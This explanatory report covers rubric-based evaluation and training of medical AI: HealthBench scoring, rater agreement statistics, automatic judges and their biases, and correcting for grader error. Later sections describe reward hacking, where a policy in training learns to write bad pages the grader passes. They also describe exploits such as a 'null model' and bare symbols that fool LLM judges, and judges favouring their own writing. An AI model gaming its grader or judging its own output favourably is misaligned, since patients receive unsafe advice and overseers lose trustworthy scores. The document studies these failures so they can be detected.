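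*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) explains that HealthBench's developers wrote 34 general criteria in advance and attached one to a question if at least two-thirds of clinicians considered it relevant. These make up 14.1% of the criteria in use, and a physician wrote each of the others for one question. General criteria are easy to reuse and allow comparisons across thousands of conversations, but they cannot include details specific to one question, such as the correct dose of a drug.

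The scoring rule is the one the charity used above. If *wⱼ* is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *zⱼ* is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ *wⱼzⱼ* / Σ max(*wⱼ*, 0).

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure after treatment. A response earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. The response tested in the paper mentioned fluids and clotting factor but gave no dose and no instruction to call for help, so it scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. Having two criteria about emergency help distinguishes a response that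 tells the clinician to call for help at once (+10) from one that does so late (0) or never (−10).

According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the protocol's final result is an average that weights every conversation equally, however many criteria it has. A model can therefore do well overall while failing badly in a few emergencies.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 of them made using the general criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same response on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the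 particular case or on chance.

Missing information was one of the few causes of disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas could identify. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, the figure was 13.4%, so unsettled science didn't seem to produce extra disagreement. The charity might therefore reduce disputes by asking patients for their age, their other drugs and any kidney trouble before anyone judges the page. This would probably help only modestly, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so we don't know how often a doctor would have changed her own judgment.

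Physicians' own answers also meet only some of the criteria that physicians write. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 equally weighted criteria each. Hospital physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since 80 of the 135 physicians who wrote or graded answers were residents. But a rubric also lists every point its writers considered relevant, while a doctor writing to a patient chooses the few that matter. Unless such a rubric penalises padding, it favours long answers. Length can also sway automatic graders, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 questions from clinicians.

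### Rubrics written by machines

Zheng and colleagues needed 141 physicians to construct their 2,500 cases, and the charity receives 10,000 questions every month. It can ask doctors to write specific criteria for a test set, but a model would have to write them for all 10,000 questions.

A model can judge responses less accurately with a rubric it wrote from the question alone than with no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o as a judge on JudgeBench, a set of paired responses in which one is known to be better. GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the question alone, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When it saw sample responses before writing the rubric, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

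Shen and colleagues blame criteria that are too broad, that favour the worse response, or that repeat one another. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, tries to remove all three faults:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Discusses bleeding" might become "names black stools as a warning sign" and "tells him to go to hospital if he sees them".
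3. The method discards any criterion that prefers a weak model's responses to a stronger model's, and any that largely duplicates another.
4. The cycle stops once the method has rejected a set number of proposals. The remaining criteria receive weights that count overlapping ones less.

The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to 20, and accuracy rose to 73.3%.

The last step matters because repeated criteria add less information than their number suggests. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's chance of error, which falls as the criteria's combined signal grows relative to their combined noise. If *m* criteria are equally informative, have equal weights, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, their formula implies that together they are worth

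*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty criteria are worth only about two. Ten ways of checking that a page sounds reassuring would mostly repeat one judgment.

JudgeBench contains questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so it tests taste very little. On a larger set of ordinary people's preferences between chatbot replies, the improvement was smaller, from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7% with one. Step 3 also assumes that the stronger model's responses are better. This is a reasonable guess about medical accuracy, but the step could remove a criterion that correctly favours the weaker model's plainer prose.

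Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, argue that poor rubrics often result from the question. For example, a request to explain machine learning has so many good answers that any rubric will be either incomplete or vague. Narrowing the question can backfire if the model rewriting it invents details. In one example, a person asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A naive rewrite asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the resulting criteria required a figure that none of the four sample responses gave. All four failed all six criteria, so the rubric could not distinguish between them.

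QUBRIC rewrites the question and the rubric together. It extracts key points from the answers of several strong models and builds a realistic scenario around one or two of them. The testosterone question became one about an Olympic powerlifter with a specific, high test result. A model then compares a strong answer with a weaker one and turns the differences into criteria, such as whether the response rules out natural causes. On ten of the 13 criteria, some sample responses now passed and others failed. On a benchmark of difficult requests, a model scored 71.0 before training, 68.6 after training with rubrics for the original questions, and 76.5 when trained with the rewritten questions instead.

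Zhang and colleagues also compared criteria that contain the answer, such as "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding," with criteria that leave it to the judge, such as "gives a scientifically accurate explanation." Different judge models agreed more often on criteria that contained the answer, though the comparison included only 59 criteria that did not.

Changing the questions is a sensible way to prepare training material, but the charity can't choose what its patients ask. A woman who writes "is my blood pressure ok?" needs a reply to that question, and a good reply may mostly be a request for more information.

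### Comparing pages without a rubric

Doctors can also judge whole pages. If they mark each page out of ten, the marks will depend partly on the doctor. One doctor's 8 may be another's 6, and the same doctor may become harsher during an afternoon. Asking doctors to choose between two pages for the same patient removes most of this problem, because a strict doctor is strict about both. The comparison should be blind, so that doctors don't know which model or person wrote each page, and the order should be random in case they favour the page they read first.

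However, a comparison gives only relative information. One page can beat another even when both are dangerous, so the charity also needs some absolute questions, such as "Would you let this page go to the patient?"

The charity also has to decide whom to ask. A pharmacist will notice a wrong dose that most patients would miss. But she already knows what an anticoagulant is, so she may be a poor judge of whether the page explains it. Patients can better judge whether they understood a page and how it made them feel. The charity could ask pharmacists about safety and patients about clarity, instead of asking either group for an overall verdict.

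Length and polish may impress both groups, especially if they are tired or paid by the page. This may be partly why reward models learn to favour long answers. The charity can check for a length effect by looking separately at pairs of similar length. If the new model wins only when its page is longer, doctors may be rewarding the extra words.

To rank several versions of a model, researchers often use the *Bradley–Terry model*. This is the reward-model formula given earlier, applied to whole versions instead of single answers. If *s* = e^*r* is the strength of a version, the probability that version *i* beats version *j* is

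*sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*).

A program finds the strengths that make the doctors' choices most probable. If version A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 2.25 : 1.5 : 1, and A should beat C in 69% of comparisons. The charity can therefore rank versions that nobody has compared directly.

The prediction may be wrong. Doctors might prefer A to B because it is safer, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is much shorter. No set of strengths can represent all three preferences, but the program will still produce a ranking.

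### Measuring agreement

Whichever method the charity uses, it needs to know how closely its raters agree. The share of pages on which they give the same verdict can be misleading when one verdict is rare. If two doctors read the same 100 pages and each flags five as dangerous, but they never flag the same page, they still agree on 90% of the pages.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

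κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement we would expect if each doctor flagged pages at random at her usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For these doctors *pₑ* is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. Another statistic, *Gwet's AC₁*, estimates chance agreement differently so that a rare verdict doesn't pull the result down. On the same data it gives 0.89. Kappa is more useful here because the charity most needs its doctors to identify the dangerous pages.

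HealthBench's physicians judged criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. They agreed roughly 77.5% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36. Akyürek and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.59 for legal and financial experts who graded responses against the rubrics in their study. This may be because those rubrics had criteria specific to each question, while the HealthBench physicians judged general ones. But the fields, raters and responses also differed.

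Agreement can be much lower for writing. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields including writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault: too little content for the length, irrelevant material, errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic writing, poor coherence, and the wrong tone. Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by models. They decided whether each text was slop overall, then marked the passages that showed any of the faults.

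The editors tended to mark the same passages, with 64% to 80% of marked passages in the news articles overlapping for each pair of editors. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will overlap somewhat by luck. The editors agreed less about what was wrong with a passage. Agreement (AC₁) was 0.75 for factual errors and 0.73 for bias, but 0.24 for both relevance and tone, and 0.15 for structure. Agreement on whether a text was slop overall was near chance, with kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.11.

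Shaib and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to how seldom editors called a text slop. But editors called 36% of articles slop on average, and AC₁ was still only 0.07 to 0.21, so the disagreement seems real. Texts with more faults marked were considerably more likely to be called slop, so the overall verdicts weren't arbitrary. Editors may see many of the same faults but differ in how many they will tolerate. The faults that mattered most also varied with the purpose of the text. Tone and padding weighed more in news articles, while factual errors and poor structure weighed more in short answers.

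Some of this disagreement can be resolved. After a trial round, the editors found that most of their disputes were about terminology and how much to mark, and they revised the guide accordingly. More discussion won't settle a difference of taste, such as one doctor's preference for a blunt warning and another's for a gentle one. If the charity makes its doctors agree on one answer, it will get a higher kappa but lose the information that patients may differ in the same way. It might do better to record both preferences and decide which page suits which reader.

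### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that doctors prefer a new model's pages to the old model's 55% of the time. With too few comparisons, the charity couldn't distinguish this from an even split. The usual formula for the number required is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference from 50%. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. With *d* = 0.05, the formula gives about 780 comparisons. If each takes five minutes, that is 65 hours of doctors' time. A 60% win rate would require only about 200 comparisons, and a 52% win rate about 4,900.

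The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten doctors judging the same 78 pairs would also produce 780 verdicts, but with less information, because doctors tend to react alike to the same page. If their verdicts on a pair had a correlation of 0.3, the 780 would be equivalent to only about 210 independent ones. Spreading the doctors over more questions is usually better.

Careless verdicts also increase the number of comparisons needed. If doctors chose the wrong page in a random fifth of comparisons, a true 55% advantage would appear as 53%, and the charity would need almost 2,200 comparisons to detect it. Confirming a small improvement therefore takes many comparisons, and a team that tries a new version every week will seldom be able to test each one properly.

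### Mistaking the checklist for quality

A rubric can be clear, specific and easy to apply but still measure the wrong thing. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) makes this objection to automated scoring of scientific papers. Hullman examined 23 papers that link machine-detectable signals to research quality. These signals include whether the code reproduces the reported results, whether the findings hold in new data, and whether researchers published their analysis plan in advance.

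Hullman accepts such checks as tests of basic integrity, which a paper with invented citations should fail. But passing them doesn't show that a paper is good science, and she argues that reformers often treat good habits as if they showed this. A false result can replicate reliably if every repetition contains the same measurement error. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than its rival, so a filter for accuracy could have held it back.

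The value of a signal also depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Using a model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman calculates that statistical significance and successful replication both help to identify results with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but that neither improves on what one would already assume about whether a reported effect points in the right direction.

The charity's criterion about explaining medical terms has the same weakness. It stands in for the patient's understanding, but a page that stops to define twelve terms meets it while being harder to follow. Hullman recommends that anyone proposing a signal state what it is meant to show, what decision it will inform, what assumption connects the two, when that assumption fails, and how people will change their behaviour once the signal affects decisions. She doesn't expect this to produce a checklist that nobody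 can game. The objection is weaker against the warning about ibuprofen, because a page without that warning is unsafe whatever its other merits. It is stronger against the total score, which depends on many debatable choices. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear rationale for weighting one point above another.

The best defence of rubrics is that other people can inspect and correct them. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with authoritative guidelines, using a language model and manual checks. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had direct support and 28 contradicted the guidelines. OpenAI can now correct those 28. Nobody could have audited unexplained preferences in the same way. Such audits are especially useful because, as *MDIA* (2026) points out, a company that issues a benchmark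 may also be selling the models it ranks.

Inspecting a rubric is a better way to find wrong criteria than missing ones. Checking the charity's rubric against any guideline would not show that it fails to penalise a frightening tone. Blind comparisons can help find missing criteria. If doctors keep preferring pages that the rubric scores lower, the charity can compare the two pages to find what the rubric overlooked.

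## Building an automatic grader and testing it against experts

Blind comparisons by doctors are the best evidence the charity can get about its pages, but training needs judgments much faster than doctors can supply them. If the policy wrote eight answers to each of 10,000 questions and repeated this ten times, training would need 800,000 grades. At five minutes each, that is about 67,000 hours of reading, or more than 30 years of full-time work. So developers build an automatic grader that imitates the experts, and use the experts' time to test how well it does.

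### Types of grader

A judge model is the quickest to set up, since the charity only has to write a prompt containing the patient's question, the page and the rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that GPT-4.1 graded 47 school essays in ten seconds for $0.19. At that rate, grading a month's 10,000 pages would cost about $40, and the 800,000 training grades about $3,200. Developers use judge models to compare versions of a model and, increasingly, to supply the reward in training. For instance, in *QuRL*, Wei, Zong and colleagues (2026) assemble a rubric for each question from online sources and train a model to score well on it.

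Dev and colleagues compared a plain rubric with four more elaborate ways of prompting the judge on school essays, biology answers, records of a model ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests. They measured error as the average gap between the grader's mark and the experts' mark, as a share of the scale. The plain rubric did best overall. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail made little difference on the essays, but it raised GPT-4.1's error on the replies to harmful requests from 10% to 44%. An automatic search for a better prompt raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 12% to 33%, perhaps because the search had tuned the prompt on invented examples. Smaller models sometimes benefited from checking one item at a time, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26% to 16%.

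Shen and colleagues made a judge more accurate by splitting its criteria, which seems to conflict with these results. But they were improving rubrics that a model had written, while the RAND team started with rubrics that people had already written and tested.

A reward model takes more preparation, because the charity first has to collect comparisons. Its doctors would need over 400 hours to make 5,000 of them at five minutes each. Developers then take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, and adjust the model to minimise

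L = −E[log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))].

Here *x* is the question, *y₊* the answer that the expert preferred, *y₋* the answer she rejected, *r* the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the expert's choice, as in the preference formula given earlier. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the comparisons. If the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly, and hardly at all on pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

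Adding ten points to every page's score would leave the loss unchanged, so if the charity wants a pass mark, it has to set one using doctors' verdicts on single pages. A reward model takes little compute to run because it produces a score without writing any text, so developers use it where they need many scores, in training and in best-of-*n*.

Some graders reason before they score. Such a grader might list the warnings on the warfarin page, compare each with the rubric, and then give a mark. This makes most sense when the grader has to work something out, such as whether the suggested doses of paracetamol add up to more than the daily limit. A doctor can also check the written reasons, although they may not be what determined the mark. Reasoning costs more because the grader may write several hundred words about each page, so the charity might reserve it for difficult pages or for auditing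 a sample. The RAND study excluded reasoning models because of their cost and delay, and because their verdicts are harder to reproduce.

### How often judges agree with experts

Judge models became popular with MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark that includes human comparisons of chatbots' answers. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts, early studies found high agreement between judges and people, but also that judges favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own writing.

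Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the test with 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench's 2,391 expert comparisons, the judges chose the same answer as the expert 79% to 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it. At the paper's suggested chance rate of one third, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that the expert called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them, so much of the gap may come from disagreement about when two answers are equally good.

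Newer judges have improved much more at recognising correct answers than at predicting preferences. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively better answer, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o (2024) to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On MT-Bench, the two OpenAI models scored almost the same, 0.45 and 0.46. Judges may have made little progress on taste, or the experts' choices may be too inconsistent for progress to show. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so the newer ones might do better in normal use.

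A kappa of 0.45 may be as high as two doctors would reach with each other. The physicians who applied HealthBench's general criteria reached only about 0.36. The charity should therefore measure how well its doctors agree on its own pages before deciding whether a grader agrees with them well enough.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people without special training in the subject. On the essays, the model's marks were off by 13% of the scale and the nonexperts' by 16%, a small but statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, the model's error was 12% and the nonexperts' 19%, but the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for variation between individual graders. Only three people graded each set. Grading the 47 essays took each person about five hours and cost $300 per person. These results are good evidence for replacing nonexperts with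 a model, but not for replacing experts, because accuracy was measured against the experts' marks. The study's larger reductions in error, of 9 to 25 percentage points, are relative to weaker automatic graders.

Medical researchers often do little to test their LLM judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that half of the 49 studies it reviewed used at most two human evaluators, and calls the lack of bias tests the biggest gap in their methods. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that judges can agree well with physicians, but that nobody yet knows whether they can detect when they lack the grounds for a verdict.

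### Position, length and the judge's own style

Agreement figures can hide errors that all go in the same direction, and those errors matter most in training. For example, some judges favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position departed from 50%. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. The small model therefore chose one position about 69% of the time. It also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so checking only for consistency would have made it look like an excellent judge.

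*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, found that judges on average favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language it tested. In 16% of comparisons of overall quality, they chose whichever answer came first, even after the answers were swapped. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This is straightforward, but it doubles the number of judgments.

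The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers, and suggest that length bias has become much less of a problem. Yet *PRIMEAPE* found that two of the same judges favoured longer answers more than people did, GPT-4o-mini by 11 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 10. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a judge with little length bias on one kind of text may have more on another. The charity would have to test this on its own pages, for instance by adding harmless padding to some of them and checking whether the marks rise.

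A model's preference for its own writing is harder to measure, since a good model may rank its answers first simply because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. If the other seven models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model shows a bias of two places.

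All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. A rubric did not remove the bias, and telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it only slightly. The effect was about half as large in simulated conversations between doctors and patients. The study shows that a model ranks its own answers higher than other models do, but without doctors' rankings it can't show which judge was right.

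The charity should therefore avoid grading its pages with the model that writes them. Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from different companies. This will help only to the extent that the judges' biases differ, and *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

### Empty answers that score well

Judges can also pass answers that no person would accept. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply, worded to exploit the judge, to every request. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though that benchmark corrects for length, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges sometimes accept a bare symbol, or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one, as a correct answer. Ansari and colleagues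 cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

If a policy in training happens to earn a high mark with an empty reply, it will produce more of them, even though the null model was a deliberate attack and ordinary models don't normally answer patients with a punctuation mark. Developers can reduce this weakness by adding such replies to the grader's training data as examples of failure, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that this helps considerably. The charity could test its grader on blank pages, introductions with nothing after them and good answers to the wrong question, and a grader that gives any of these a high mark is not ready to train a model.

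### Graders of prose

Model judges have particular trouble with prose. A blogger who drafts essays with Claude had a model write the same paragraph five times and asked a judge model to choose the best version, but thought the winner was worse than the original. In a blind ranking of human paragraphs against model rewrites, the blogger preferred the human version in 90% of cases and the judge preferred it in 5%. If the judge's verdicts were reversed, it would usually pick the human paragraph, but it might still be poor at choosing among five paragraphs that a model had written.

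This is one person's taste. The blogger's next experiment also suggests that the judge did poorly partly because it was asked for a single overall verdict. The blogger replaced it with a program that counts stock phrases and a panel of judges that each look for one kind of flaw in the argument, then had a model revise each paragraph until these graders flagged few problems. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the results to a model's single rewrite and chose them about as often as the human originals. However, the blogger had also designed the graders, and recognised some of the human paragraphs.

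Larger studies have found a similar bias. Researchers at Meta, for example, found that judges prefer machine-written sections of scientific papers. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 writing comparisons, most of them made by experts. One dataset pairs human writing with machine writing. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on only 7.5% of these pairs, while the later o3 agreed on 67.7%, so the bias varies between models.

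Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a reward model on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. Each edit implies that the edited version is better than the original. These pairs are especially informative because the two versions differ mainly in what the editor thought was wrong. The writers had also scored each version from 1 to 10, and the best reward model was trained on both the pairs and the scores. It averaged 74.3% on the benchmark, compared with 64.3% for o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. A general-purpose reward model that scored 93% on a standard test scored only 60.5% on this benchmark.

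These averages overstate how well the new reward model judges writing in general. It scored 99.8% on pairs of human and machine writing, where a judge can pick the right one just by recognising which is the machine's. It also did much better than o3 on a dataset of edited paragraphs like those it was trained on. On the other three datasets, o3 averaged 70.8% and the reward model 66.3%. On ordinary users' preferences, the reward model scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

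Reasoning models did no better as judges either. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.7% and 46.0%, while GPT-4o scored 54.3% with five examples in its prompt. Training on explanations did help. A grader based on Llama 3.1 scored 57.6% after training on pairs alone, 67.3% when it also learned to write its reasons, and 70.2% when it saw written reasons during training but gave only a verdict in the test.

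In the most useful test for the charity, Chakrabarty and colleagues had a model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, then selected the version their reward model scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked that version, the first draft and a randomly chosen edit, but not the other 18 edits. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Across all pairs, the experts preferred the version with the higher score 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual expert agreed with the scores only 55% of the time.

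A grader of this kind can raise average quality, even though experts reject about a third of its choices. They tend to be more reliable when the gap in scores is large, which gives some indication of when to trust them. But the grader can't guarantee a minimum standard, because the best of 20 drafts may still be bad.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

The charity can measure its grader's errors with a *held-out set* of pages that nobody has used to train the grader or adjust its prompt:

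1. Doctors judge each page as good or bad without seeing the grader's verdict, and settle any disagreements by a rule agreed in advance.
2. The grader judges the same pages.
3. The charity calculates the *false-pass rate*, which is the share of bad pages that the grader passes, and the *false-fail rate*, which is the share of good pages that it fails.
4. It uses these rates to correct the grader's results on all its other pages.

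For the last step, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that two statisticians published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. As before, *p* is the true share of good pages, *s* the share of good pages that pass and *f* the false-pass rate. The grader's overall pass rate *a* combines good pages that pass with bad ones that pass:

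*a* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the grader passes 95% of good pages and 30% of bad ones, and 80% of all pages pass, then the true share of good pages is (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 77%. The correction is small because the bad pages that pass and the good pages that fail nearly cancel out. If only 40% of a model's pages were good, the same grader would pass 56% of them, which overstates the share of good pages by 16 points.

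The held-out set doesn't need to contain the same proportion of good pages as the monthly output, because the formula uses only the error rates. The charity can therefore add extra bad pages, which would otherwise be scarce if the model is good. But they have to be bad in the same ways as the model's own bad pages, or the false-pass rate will be wrong. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections become biased when the proportion of good pages differs between the held-out set and the output.

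The doctors' sample also limits how precise the corrected figure can be. If they judge 200 random pages, of which about 154 are good and 46 bad, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 77% plus or minus 6 points, even with 10,000 automatic grades. Counting the good pages among those 200, without using the grader, would give much the same margin. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be to improve on that margin. If its two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and lower still when most pages are good or most are bad. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers, though even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

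The grader can still save work if the charity reuses the same error rates for several months of pages. Reusing them is valid only while the rates stay the same, and training tends to change them. The policy learns to write whatever the grader passes, which can include bad pages whose flaws the grader misses. Scale Labs warns that in training with rubrics, the judge's scores can keep rising while true quality declines.

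Suppose training raises the pass rate from 80% to 88%. With the old error rates, the formula gives 89% good pages, an apparent improvement of 12 points. But if the false-pass rate has risen from 30% to 60%, the true share is (0.88 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or 80%, an improvement of only 3 points.

Patients could even be worse off after training. If the charity sends out only pages that pass, the share of bad pages among them rises from about 9% (0.23 × 0.30/0.80) to about 14% (0.20 × 0.60/0.88). The model writes slightly better pages on average, but the grader misses so many more of the bad ones that patients receive more of them.

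The charity therefore has to repeat the validation after training, using pages from the new model. Another 200 pages would not reliably show whether quality had improved by 3 points, because the margin of error on the corrected figure would be about 12 points. But they would probably show that the grader was passing a larger share of bad pages. It would have passed about 14 of the 46 bad pages in the first sample and about 24 of the 40 in the second, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

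## Training a model against a grader, and how the grades stop meaning quality

The charity's unchanged grader passed a larger share of bad pages after training because the model had learned to write the kinds of bad pages that the grader misses. The basic training procedure does not prevent this, because it treats a mistaken mark the same as a deserved one.

### One round of training

Recent experiments with rubrics mostly use a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same question. One round goes like this:

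1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, typically 8 or 16.
2. A judge model reads each answer alongside the rubric and decides which criteria hold.
3. A program combines these decisions into a reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. The training algorithm makes the answers that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

The policy then answers more questions, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times. For step 3, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

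*R* = (Σ₊ *wⱼgⱼ* + Σ₋ |*wⱼ*|(1 − *gⱼ*)) / Σ |*wⱼ*|,

where *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *gⱼ* is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. Unlike HealthBench's formula, this one gives points for avoiding a fault, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The charity's warfarin rubric has 30 positive points and 12 negative ones, so a page can collect up to 42.

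Step 4 turns each reward into an *advantage*, which is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four pages for the man on warfarin, and the grader makes no mistakes:

| Page | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five positive criteria but explains at length how warfarin works | 40 | 0.95 | +1.41 |
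| Meets all five positive criteria but recommends naproxen | 32 | 0.76 | +0.16 |
| Warns against ibuprofen and tells him to keep taking his warfarin | 30 | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Only warns against ibuprofen | 22 | 0.52 | −1.41 |

Training will make the page that recommends naproxen slightly more likely and the short, safe page slightly less likely. The advantage applies to the whole page, so the good sentences make the dangerous one more likely too. In a group of better pages, the naproxen page would score below average, and training would make it less likely. If all four pages had earned the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from them, which is why trainers want rubrics that distinguish between answers.

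### Evidence that training with rubrics works

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded 16 answers to each question. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a version trained on direct marks from 1 to 10 with no rubric. For the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark, which worked better than adding up points with fixed weights.

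A smaller experiment used some HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. Training with direct marks led to a score of 23.9%. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and rubrics that a model had written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Physicians' own rubrics did no better, at 34.8%, and rubrics that the model wrote without reference answers led to only 32.0%. So most of the improvement over direct marks came from giving the grader expert information, and turning it into criteria added a few more points.

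GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning that model's grading preferences. But the version trained on direct marks had the same opportunity to learn them. A policy trained with science rubrics also scored 7% higher, in relative terms, than its direct-mark counterpart on a multiple-choice science test, where matching a grader's preferences hardly helps.

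In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. A separate step used a language model to extract a research goal, ten criteria for a good plan and a reference solution from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers. The model being trained received only the goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the model from before this training, but it also received the criteria and the reference solution, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost.

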